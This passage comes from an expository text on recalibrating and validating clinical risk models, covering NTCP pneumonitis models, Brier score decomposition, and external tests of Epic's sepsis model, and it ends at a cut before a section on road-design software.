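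Refitting every coefficient on a small sample risks *overfitting*, where the coefficients reflect chance patterns in that sample. The model then fits those patients very well, but its predictions for new patients are too extreme. Building a new model is riskier still, because the analyst also selects inputs that may predict well in the sample only by chance.

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes through all these stages with data from 580 lung cancer patients at one centre. Of these patients, 178 developed symptomatic radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung after radiotherapy. One of the models tested, by Appelt and colleagues, was developed on data from patients who had received an older form of radiotherapy, and it severely underestimated the risk. Chen and colleagues used a procedure for finding the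 smallest sufficient update, then built simpler and newer models.

| Version | Intercept | Coefficient of mean lung dose | Calibration slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4.76 | 0.138 | 0.616 | 0.628 |
| New intercept | −1.76 | 0.138 | 0.616 | 0.628 |
| Intercept and slope | −1.13 | 0.085 | 1 | 0.628 |
| Refitted, with lung dose as the only input | −1.74 | 0.164 | 1 | 0.666 |
| New model with other inputs | −0.87 | 0.120 | 1 | 0.708 |

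The new intercept is 3 higher, which multiplies every patient's odds by about 20. This corrects the average prediction but leaves the predictions too spread out. The slope update multiplies every coefficient by 0.616 and corrects the spread. Neither update changes the AUC. Removing the clinical inputs, such as smoking and other lung disease, raised the AUC, so their old coefficients had been making the ranking worse in this hospital.

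The perfect slopes in the last three rows don't show that these versions will work elsewhere, because Chen and colleagues calculated them on the same patients they used for fitting. The new model also shows how overfitting can arise. Its coefficient for current smokers is −2.15, which cuts their predicted odds of pneumonitis to about a ninth, but only eight of the 580 patients were current smokers.

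### Which part of the score each update can improve

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, use a formula that shows what recalibration can achieve:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

For yes/no outcomes, a common choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. Lower scores are better. The analyst scores three forecasts on the same patients: the original predictions (S), the same predictions after recalibration (S_C), and a constant forecast that gives everybody the average frequency (S_R). Then

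miscalibration = S − S_C

discrimination = S_R − S_C

uncertainty = S_R

Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated predictions score than the constant forecast. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, and for the Brier score it is f(1 − f), where f is the event frequency.

Suppose a model gives 600 patients a 10% risk and 300 patients a 40% risk, so its average prediction is 20%. The hospital records 30 events in the low-risk group (5%) and 60 in the high-risk group (20%), or 10% overall. The model's Brier score is 0.100. Recalibrated predictions of 5% and 20% would score 0.085, and a forecast of 10% for everyone would score 0.090. Miscalibration is therefore 0.015, discrimination 0.005 and uncertainty 0.090. The model scores worse than the constant forecast even though it correctly ranks the two groups by risk.

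A quick way to estimate the new intercept is to compare the log-odds of the two averages:

a ≈ ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81

A prediction of 40% has log-odds of −0.41. Subtracting 0.81 gives −1.22, or 22.9%, and the same shift turns a prediction of 10% into 4.7%. The new average is 10.8% instead of 10%, because averaging log-odds is not the same as averaging probabilities. An exact fit would move the intercept by −0.90, but the approximate update still lowers the Brier score from 0.100 to 0.085 and removes nearly all the miscalibration.

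When b is positive, a + bL rises with L, so the update does not change the ranking of patients or the AUC. When b is zero, all patients get the same prediction, and when b is negative, the ranking reverses.

Recalibrating with the best-fitting curve that never falls leaves the discrimination term unchanged, because only the order of the predictions determines that curve. Dimitriadis and Puke recommend a straight line instead, because flexible curves tend to overfit. With a line, a logistic update can change the term slightly. They also warn that calculating the terms with a logistic curve can make them negative, which would be hard to interpret.

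Refitting the coefficients or adding inputs can change discrimination because it reorders patients by predicted risk. Updating the model does not change the uncertainty term, but redefining the outcome can.

Correcting the diabetes model's average prediction at Murakami Memorial Hospital barely raised its accuracy index. The index is the difference between discrimination and miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. Because discrimination was small, the correction could not raise the index much.

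Good calibration alone is also a poor reason to choose a model. Dimitriadis and Puke compared two forecasts of how much a stock index future would fluctuate. A standard calibration test rejected only one of them, but that forecast had the better (lower) overall score, 1.78 against 2.52. It discriminated better (6.73 against 5.95), which far outweighed its miscalibration of 0.03.

### Separating a changed patient mix from wrong coefficients

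A model's AUC can fall in a new hospital even if its coefficients are correct there, because patients who resemble each other more in age and severity are harder to rank. The *model-based c-statistic* estimates how much of the change in AUC comes from this similarity. It is the AUC the model would have in the new hospital if all its predictions were correct.

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes how to calculate the AUC a model would have in new patients if its predictions were correct. The analyst draws an artificial outcome for each patient using the model's predicted probability, so a patient with a 30% prediction has the event in about 30% of draws. The analyst then calculates the AUC on the artificial outcomes, with at least 100 draws per patient for a stable figure. This needs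 the new patients' inputs but not their real outcomes.

The difference between the AUC in the original setting and the model-based AUC is due to the patient mix, while the difference between the model-based AUC and the actual AUC in the new hospital points to wrong coefficients. Refitting the coefficients and recalculating the AUC then shows how much of the loss refitting could recover.

Nieboer and colleagues tested this in simulations with one input. In one scenario, the new patients varied less but the coefficient stayed the same. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the model-based figure fell equally in the largest samples, so the change in patient mix explained the whole drop. In another, the new patients varied 1.5 times as much, but the true coefficient was 2 instead of 3. The model-based figure rose to 0.96, but the AUC stayed at 0.92 because the greater variety of patients offset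 the effect of the wrong coefficient.

An alternative test based only on whether the AUC had fallen was misleading in both scenarios. It flagged a problem in 18% to 39% of the simulations where the coefficient was still correct, but in no more than 3% of those where the coefficient was wrong.

They also took a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury and tested it on patients from 14 other studies. Its AUC was 0.71 in the data used to develop it. In one study the AUC fell to 0.68, close to the model-based AUC of 0.69, which assumes the coefficients are correct, so the coefficients were probably sound. In another it fell to 0.69, but the model-based AUC was 0.77, and refitting would have raised the actual AUC to 0.73. The AUC alone would have made the model look slightly better in the study where its coefficients were wrong.

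van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, replace the artificial outcomes with a formula and add a further stage. They estimate the calibration intercept and slope in the new setting, apply them to the predictions and calculate the model-based figure again. For a brain injury model built on patients from 19 European centres, the expected AUC was 0.85. The patient mix in 36 centres outside Europe lowered it to 0.83, and the recalibrated predictions, with an intercept of 1.44 and a slope of 0.90, lowered it to 0.78. The mix therefore accounted for 2 points of the drop and the model's poorer fit for 5.

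This division assumes the recorded data are accurate. Noisier instruments at a new hospital will make the recorded inputs vary more, which can raise the model-based figure while the real AUC falls. The gap would look like a fault in the coefficients, even though input error caused it. Wrongly recorded outcomes can have a similar effect.

### Two validations from 2026

Chen and colleagues tested their new pneumonitis model on 100 patients at another centre without changing any coefficient. Its AUC of 0.718 was close to the AUC where it was developed, but its predictions were too high. The calibration slope was 1.133 and the intercept shift was −1.043. Because the slope was so near 1, a new intercept would be a suitable correction. Applying the shift would lower a prediction of 40% to 19%. They suggest such an update but did not make it, because they wanted to test the original model.

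Of the 100 patients, 25 had events, so a forecast of 25% for everyone has a Brier score of 0.1875, better than the model's 0.207. The model's miscalibration therefore worsened its score more than its discrimination improved it. A new intercept could remove most of the miscalibration, which would improve the score considerably.

With only 25 events, though, the slope is very uncertain. If the log-odds had a standard deviation of about 0.8, the formula above gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.7. A much larger sample might show that the model also needs a new slope.

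The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a lower baseline risk, but the difference in incidence, 30.7% against 25%, corresponds to a shift of only −0.28. Another possible cause is an error in the input data. Their table of patient characteristics lists the average share of the lung that received at least 30 gray of radiation at the second centre as 19.68%, and the share that received at least 20 gray as 16.75%. This is impossible, because any tissue that received 30 gray also received 20. If the 30-gray values went into the model as printed, they were too high by at least 2.9 points on average and raised the log-odds by at least 0.15. The error may be only a misprint in the table, but the centre should check before it changes the intercept, because correcting the inputs later would make the new intercept wrong.

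He, Zhou and Lu (2026), *Comparative screening performance and multicenter validation of novel inflammatory biomarkers*, describes a model that estimates whether a hospital patient with type 2 diabetes has a foot ulcer. The researchers built it on 962 patients in Dujiangyan, 16.7% of whom had ulcers, and tested it on 600 patients in Fuling, where 34% did. Cholesterol, one of the inputs, was unavailable in Fuling, so they used a version without it. The calibration slope was −0.0277 and the intercept −0.6841. A new intercept could not have corrected the model, because it would have left the slope unchanged.

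With a slope so close to zero, the model's log-odds barely predict who has an ulcer. If He and colleagues fitted the intercept together with the slope, recalibrating with both would change a prediction of 10% to 35% and one of 90% to 32%. Nearly everyone would get a risk close to the average, with higher original predictions becoming slightly lower ones. Changing only the intercept would correct the average but leave the two predictions far apart.

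He and colleagues nevertheless mainly blame the difference in ulcer frequency and patient mix, and recommend a new intercept. But a new intercept shifts all predictions together, so it cannot correct them for both smokers and non-smokers. In their results, a history of smoking multiplied the odds of an ulcer by 24.4 in Dujiangyan but by 0.578 in Fuling. If the model gives a non-smoker a 10% risk, it gives an otherwise identical smoker 73%, whereas the Fuling coefficient would give that smoker 6%.

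The AUC of 0.61 reported for Fuling seems to contradict the negative slope, but it may come from coefficients refitted there, which the paper also lists. At the threshold carried over from Dujiangyan, the model flagged 66% of patients with ulcers and 62% of those without, which is barely better than chance.

Record-keeping may explain the extreme effect of smoking. In Dujiangyan, the records show a smoking history for 32% of patients with ulcers but only 2% of those without, which is surprisingly low for hospital patients, more than half of them male. Perhaps staff asked about smoking mainly when a patient had an ulcer. The smoking coefficient would then partly reflect who was asked, and refitting it in Fuling would not tell doctors how smoking affects the risk of foot ulcers. Moderate to severe infection was also more common among patients with ulcers in Dujiangyan (63%) than in Fuling (35%),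 and the model relies on a blood marker that rises with infection.

### Opposite errors that cancel out

A model can have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still be wrong for some kinds of patients. Suppose it gives all men and women a 20% risk, but the real risk is 30% for men and 10% for women. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the average prediction is correct. Recalibration can't fix the error because it uses only the prediction, which is the same for both, so the analyst has to add sex as an input.

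Calibration is easy to check by sex, but the relevant groups are often unknown. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that searches for them. It trains a network to place cases with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the difference between outcome and prediction among neighbours. A penalty stops the network from isolating single cases, whose errors are mostly chance.

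One study tested 12 language models on four sets of questions, including one of medical exam questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions held 41% of the test cases on average. Standard recalibration improved the overall figure but often worsened predictions in regions where they had been accurate. The study did not include clinical risk scores, but errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall figure for any model that outputs probabilities.

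In new data, the falls model of Archer and colleagues underestimated the risk of a serious fall in every subgroup they checked except people whose records gave their ethnicity as "other", who fell much less often. Raising the intercept for everybody would improve predictions for most patients but could worsen them for this group. The group made up 22% of the new data and only 1% of the home data, which suggests that the two record systems capture ethnicity differently.

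### Whether to recalibrate before the cause is known

In the example of 900 patients, the update from 40% to 22.9% was an improvement only if the hospital's records were complete. If they missed half the events, there were really 60 among the 600 low-risk patients and 120 among the 300 high-risk patients, which are the 10% and 40% that the original model predicted. Recalibration therefore made a correct model worse, raising its Brier score on the true outcomes from 0.140 to 0.152. If the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, none of the 300 high-risk patients will now get treatment.

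Swaminathan and colleagues use the term "reflexive recalibration" for adjusting a model without considering why it is miscalibrated. They argue that analysts should look for the cause before they change anything. Their main example is a model for the recurrence of cancer after surgery, built at Hospital A. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated because its pathologists examine tissue differently, and recalibrates it. Which version is better depends on facts that the calibration figures do not contain:

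| Pathology practice | Better model |
|---|---|
| A is typical and B is unusual | The original, in most hospitals |
| B is typical and A is unusual | The recalibrated version, in most hospitals |
| Both practices are common | Whichever matches the hospital's own practice |
| Three practices are common | One of three versions, including one that nobody has built yet |
| B is about to adopt A's practice | The original, even at B |

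They expect outright harm from automatic recalibration when B is unusual or about to change, and poorer results when several practices are common.

Swaminathan and colleagues use the history of the Framingham score for coronary heart disease to show how researchers adjust a score without asking why its predictions were wrong. In 2001, D'Agostino and colleagues found that the score, which was developed on a mostly white population, overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. They replaced the Framingham averages for risk factors and disease incidence with those of the new groups, but did not discuss the cause of the error. Later researchers made similar adjustments for Indigenous Australians and for a Chinese population. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that such a change is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race, which medicine now generally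 discourages unless there is a strong causal reason.

A recalibrated score can also mislead doctors if they don't know why the original score was wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a model of heart and metabolic disease that overestimated risk in a later Australian study, perhaps because more people there took statins and blood pressure drugs. If so, a new intercept would lower everyone's predicted risk to match the rate among people with access to those drugs. A doctor who saw a low predicted risk and withheld the drugs would then be removing the treatment that had kept the risk low.

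Ankerst and colleagues found that the coefficient for family history in prostate cancer risk models varied between settings, and traced this to how staff recorded it. Other hospitals can use this finding. Researchers ask every participant about family history and count even a harmless cancer in an elderly distant relative. In ordinary practice, doctors tend to note only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a young close relative. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in a clinic than in a study.

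An invented example shows why a new intercept cannot correct this. Suppose men with no family history or a mild one have a 10% risk, and men with a striking one have a 25% risk. If half the histories recorded in a study are mild, the study's model predicts a 17.5% risk for men with a recorded history. In a clinic that records only striking histories, men with a recorded history have a real risk of 25%. Raising the intercept would correct some of this error but would also raise the predictions for men without a family history, which were almost right. Once the cause is known, any clinic can choose a model whose inputs match its own records, without first collecting outcomes.

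Swaminathan and colleagues also object that "local" has no clear meaning. Patients in London may differ more from patients in north-east England than from those in Paris. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so validating a sepsis model separately in each would be impractical.

Researchers who favour recalibration start from the model a hospital already has. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, discarding a miscalibrated model is premature because simple updates often improve it. Its example is a breast cancer model tested in eight countries, where the calibration slope in a new country could plausibly lie between 0.41 and 1.58. Different death rates, different effects of the inputs or missing inputs could explain this range. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration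 Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, accept that analysts can sometimes find and address the cause of miscalibration, but consider recalibration appropriate in other cases. One of their methods gives most weight to accuracy near the treatment threshold, where an error is most likely to change a decision. Both papers predate the criticism, so neither answers it directly.

The argument for acting early is that causes often cannot be established in time, and patients receive wrong predictions in the meantime. Archer and colleagues' results support the first point. Their model predicted too few falls in practices that used a different record system, although the inputs looked similar. Even with data on 5.6 million patients, they could not explain why. They suspected differences in the outcomes or in how staff recorded them, but they had taken falls in both groups from the same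 national hospital and death records, using the same codes.

Swaminathan and colleagues' examples are also less conclusive than their argument requires. For the Australian study, they list both the drugs and a different definition of cardiovascular disease as possible causes. For the prostate model, they name family history, changes in biopsy technique and changes in tumour grading. Many of these explanations are plausible guesses made after the event. Swaminathan and colleagues concede that a full investigation needs expertise and data that may not be available, but maintain that even partial knowledge of the cause leads to better adjustments.

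The evidence that simple updates help is mixed. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a new intercept and slope improved calibration in a New York hospital system, overall and across patient subgroups, and generally did better than a new intercept alone. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, updated models were still poorly calibrated, probably because the inputs had different effects in the new population. Archer and colleagues recalibrated their falls model on data from its original setting before testing it elsewhere. At ten years, the ratio of observed to expected falls in the new data was 1.84 with the recalibrated model and 1.68 with the original, so the average error grew, although the predictions looked better on the calibration plot. These studies measured calibration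 or estimated clinical benefit, and none followed patients to see whether the update prevented harm.

The pathology scenarios are a weaker argument against a local update than they seem. Even if Hospital B is unusual, the recalibrated model may still be the right one for it. The harm comes when other hospitals adopt the model, or when B changes its practice and keeps using it. This is a good reason to label a recalibrated model with the hospital and period it was made for, but it doesn't justify leaving B with predictions known to be wrong.

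The objection is much stronger when the outcome records may be faulty, because updating on faulty records harms the patients it was meant to help. In the example of 900 patients, recalibration improves the Brier score by 0.0147 if the records are complete and worsens it by 0.0117 if they missed half the events. If these are the only two possibilities, updating improves the expected score when the chance that the records are complete exceeds 44%. But the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so where a missed case does far more harm than an unnecessary treatment, the hospital should be more certain that the records are complete before it lowers its predictions.

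It can often get that certainty in far less time than a full investigation would take. If the records missed half the events, 90 of the 810 patients without a recorded event had one. A doctor who re-examined 30 of these 810 files, chosen at random, would have a 3% chance of finding no missed event. This check tests for the cause of miscalibration that makes recalibration most dangerous. It would not explain every miscalibration, and it fails if patients went to another hospital and left no trace in the files.

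The hospital can also use the calibration slope to make this decision. If the slope is near 1 and the files show no sign of missed events, a new intercept is a reasonable temporary repair, as long as the hospital keeps the original model and repeats the check whenever its record-keeping or treatment changes. If the slope is near zero, as in Fuling, the hospital loses little by waiting until the cause is known, because a new intercept would not make the predictions useful.

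## A hospital sepsis alert retrained on local records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when sepsis seems likely. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also supplies their electronic records. The first version did much worse in most outside tests than on Epic's own data, and Epic now lets each hospital refit the second version to the hospital's own records. But those records are affected by the alerts themselves, because doctors treat patients differently after an alert.

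### Version 1 outside its home data

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model, a form of logistic regression, in 2018. It had built the model with data from more than 400,000 encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed two thirds of all patients with sepsis.

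Part of this gap comes from differences in measurement. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores from after a doctor had intervened. Singh thought the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, not that Epic's analysis was wrong.

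Later tests of version 1 produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). These tests differed in their methods as well as their hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 0.83 comes from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had. The 0.47 comes from a study that counted only the scores from before treatment began, and the AUC in that study was 0.62 when all scores were included. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

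Patient mix also affected the model's performance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two hospitals with rates below 5%. Hospitals with more sepsis also treat many very ill patients without it, who are hard to tell apart from those with it. This lowers the AUC, which a higher rate of sepsis doesn't do by itself.

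Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined 11 results for version 1, covering 922,754 patients. The pooled AUC was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. They attributed 99.7% of the variation between the results to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of the AUC at any one hospital. Nine of the results also come from the network just described and the other two from Michigan, and the study that found 0.83 is not included. The drop was smaller for Epic's index of general deterioration, which had a pooled AUC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests, but the AUC of its end-of-life index fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

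An AUC also doesn't measure whether an alert comes in time. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied 145,885 encounters at two emergency departments in Houston. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The model caught 14.7% of cases within six hours of an alert.

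### What version 2 changed

Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. Epic trained it on a different outcome, the research definition Sepsis-3. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and a standard score of organ failure rises by at least two points. Software infers suspicion from an order to culture blood or another body fluid, together with antibiotics. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, which ranks risk but is not a probability.

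A hospital can use the general version of Epic's sepsis model or fit the model to its own records. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, Epic fixed the type of model, the inputs and the training settings. Dutta and colleagues matched each input to the local records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters, where Epic recommends at least 35,000. Unlike an intercept or slope update, refitting can change how the model ranks patients.

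Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). All four had fitted the model to their own past records before switching it on. For the comparison, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. They excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the model unreliable for them.

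| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | Academic referral centre | Academic referral centre | Six academic and community hospitals | Safety-net hospital |
| Fitted to local records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
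| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Even at the best site, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. The 60% figure also overstates the model's performance. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught 42% of cases at Michigan, 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

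The AUC was highest at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. There, 4% of patients without sepsis set off an alert, compared with 12% in Oregon. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model had still worked as well as it did, about half of the patients it flagged would have had sepsis.

### Dividing the differences between the sites

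The AUC was 10 points higher at MetroHealth than at Michigan, and patient mix probably explains much of this. The median stay at MetroHealth was 0.2 days, so most patients went home within hours. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Michigan and Oregon had longer stays and more patients who developed sepsis after leaving the emergency department.

Across the Mass General Brigham network, the same model and definition gave an AUC of 0.92 among emergency patients who went home and 0.75 among those admitted to hospital. That 17-point gap is wider than the one between Michigan and MetroHealth. The mix of patients could therefore explain the whole difference between the four sites, although nobody has shown that it does.

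Differences in recording also belong to the input part. Hospitals vary in how quickly they take and process a blood count. Without one, the model can't produce a reliable score in the first hour, and refitting can't supply the missing result. The study therefore excluded 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis cases but only 9.8% of Emory's.

The model part is harder to isolate. Each of the four sites fitted its own version of the model, and Wong and colleagues did not calculate a model-based AUC for any of them. There is some evidence that the signs of sepsis differ between wards. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined a different model at a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance depends partly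 on the number of patients, so these figures may exaggerate the contrast.

Even after local fitting, the same score threshold would have caught different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the alert would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

It is still unknown whether local fitting helped at all. At Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals near Boston, the general version had an AUC of 0.86, within the range of the four fitted versions. Version 2 beat version 1 at all four sites, where version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, but the two also differ in model type and training outcome. The comparison also used Sepsis-3, which version 2 was trained to predict and version 1 was not. A hospital could find out whether fitting helps by running the general and fitted versions of version 2 silently on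 the same patients.

The best evidence on the measurement part of the error again comes from Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition used for federal quality reports, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Changing only the definition moved the AUC by up to 0.09, almost as much as the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth.

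The four sites all used Sepsis-3, so differences in the written definition can't explain their results. Doctors' habits still affect the labels, because a patient counts as septic only after someone orders a culture and antibiotics. A site whose doctors order these freely will record more sepsis, and a septic patient whom nobody treats will be labeled as not having sepsis. Auditing each site's labels would show how much this matters.

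### One set of scores, two AUCs

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the analyst must decide what counts as one prediction. *Patient-level scoring* uses one score per hospital stay, usually the highest. *Prediction-level scoring* treats each score as a separate forecast and checks whether sepsis follows within a set time.

In this invented example, staff record a score at four checks. Patient A develops sepsis soon after the last check, and the other two patients never do.

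| Patient | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sepsis after check 4 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| B, goes home after check 1 | 20 | | | |
| C, goes home after check 4 | 5 | 18 | 25 | 22 |

Suppose a score counts as a correct warning if sepsis follows within two checks. A patient-level analysis compares patient A's highest score in that window, 30, with the highest scores of patients B and C, 20 and 25. A ranks above both, so the AUC is 1. A prediction-level analysis compares each of A's last two scores, 10 and 30, with the seven scores that were not followed by sepsis within two checks. The 30 is higher than six of them and the 10 is higher than one, so 7 of the 14 comparisons are ranked correctly and the AUC is 0.5. The patient-level analysis leaves out A's early false alarm of 40 and the low score of 10 shortly before the sepsis.

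Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap in real data from Tufts, covering 31,951 hospitalisations during which the model ran without showing its scores to staff. At the patient level, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. For the prediction-level analysis, they asked every hour, starting two hours after admission, whether sepsis would follow within eight hours. The average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

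They argue that patient-level scoring is biased in the model's favour, because choosing which score to count requires knowing when sepsis began. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alarm, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

The result was even worse, an AUC of 0.53, when the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one. The invented example shows why. With a threshold of 25, A's score of 40 sets off an alert at check 1. If staff then mute alerts for the rest of the stay, they get no warning when A's score rises to 30 just before the sepsis.

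Prediction-level figures also depend on the method. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for individual predictions was 0.84, again with an eight-hour limit. Local fitting and the hourly averaging may each explain some of the difference from Tufts. The averaging compares patients only with others at the same stage of their stay, while an analysis that pools all hours can produce a higher AUC because the model gives higher scores early on, when most sepsis begins.

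Patient-level scoring suits a hospital that uses the model once per stay, for example to put patients on a watch list. Prediction-level scoring is closer to what doctors experience when alerts interrupt them. A hospital that compares its own AUC with Epic's has to use the same scoring method as Epic, because at Tufts the choice of method alone changed the AUC by 24 points.

### When the alert changes the records

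Suppose 100 patients have the same high score, and 30 of them would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. The alert leads doctors to give antibiotics early, and 20 of the 30 recover before their organs fail. The records then show 10 cases of sepsis, so a model retrained on them will learn that such patients have a 10% risk. If the hospital alerts doctors only when the risk is above 20%, the retrained model will trigger no alert for the next 100 patients with that score, and 30 of them will develop sepsis.

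Alerts can also add false cases to the records. Suppose another 20 of the 100 patients have failing organs because of heart disease. The alert prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, so they meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The records now show 30 cases, the same number that would have occurred without the alert, but 20 of them are not sepsis. A retrained model would learn to treat signs of heart failure as signs of sepsis.

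Wong and colleagues recognise that alerts may have affected the labels and made the model look more accurate. They were reassured that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after version 2 went live. As the example shows, though, a stable total can hide two large errors in opposite directions. They also point out that all four sites had already used version 1 for alerts, so the switch probably changed doctors' behaviour less than a new alert would have. But the old alerts may also have affected the older records, so a site that fitted version 2 to records from the years when version 1 was live may have built those effects into the new model.

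The size of these effects is unclear. One before-and-after study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model. Dutta and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because the study relied on billing codes and staff may have started to notice milder cases. In Houston, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, so they could not have prevented it. The problem should grow as the model improves, because earlier warnings give doctors more chances to prevent the sepsis that the model is supposed to learn from.

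Experts who review the labels can remove the heart patients from the list of sepsis cases, but they can't identify the 20 patients whose sepsis never developed. For that, the hospital needs some patients whose care the alert did not influence.

Running the model silently before launch, as Tufts and Mass General Brigham did, provides clean records, unaffected by alerts. This works only if no older alert is active, and only until the new alert goes live. Wong and colleagues describe silent testing of both versions as the ideal, but their sites depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

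After launch, the hospital can withhold alerts from a small random share of patients, whose doctors then rely on their own judgement. This is easier to defend while no good trial has shown that the alerts save lives. But if MetroHealth withheld alerts from 5% of encounters, it would need about seven years to collect the 35,000 that Epic recommends for fitting, so a group this small is better suited to checking a retrained model than to training one. A hospital that is just starting can switch the alert on ward by ward in random order, which gives it records unaffected by the alert from the later wards without denying anyone the alert permanently.

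If withholding alerts is unacceptable, the analyst can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. With a threshold of 25, patients who score 24 and 26 have nearly the same risk, but only those at 26 set off an alert. A sudden change in recorded sepsis at 25 would suggest that the alert is altering the records. The comparison covers only patients near the threshold, and it is less reliable if many of those at 24 pass 25 an hour later and set off alerts too.

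Analysts can also estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, which is doubtful when a doctor acts on how a patient looks. Until a hospital has patients unaffected by alerts, adjusting the alert threshold is safer than retraining the model on records made after launch. A new threshold is easy to reverse and doesn't change how the model ranks patients. Retraining also triggers the rules for changing medical software after release, which the section on safety claims covers.

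## Road-design software: the error split written into a standard procedure

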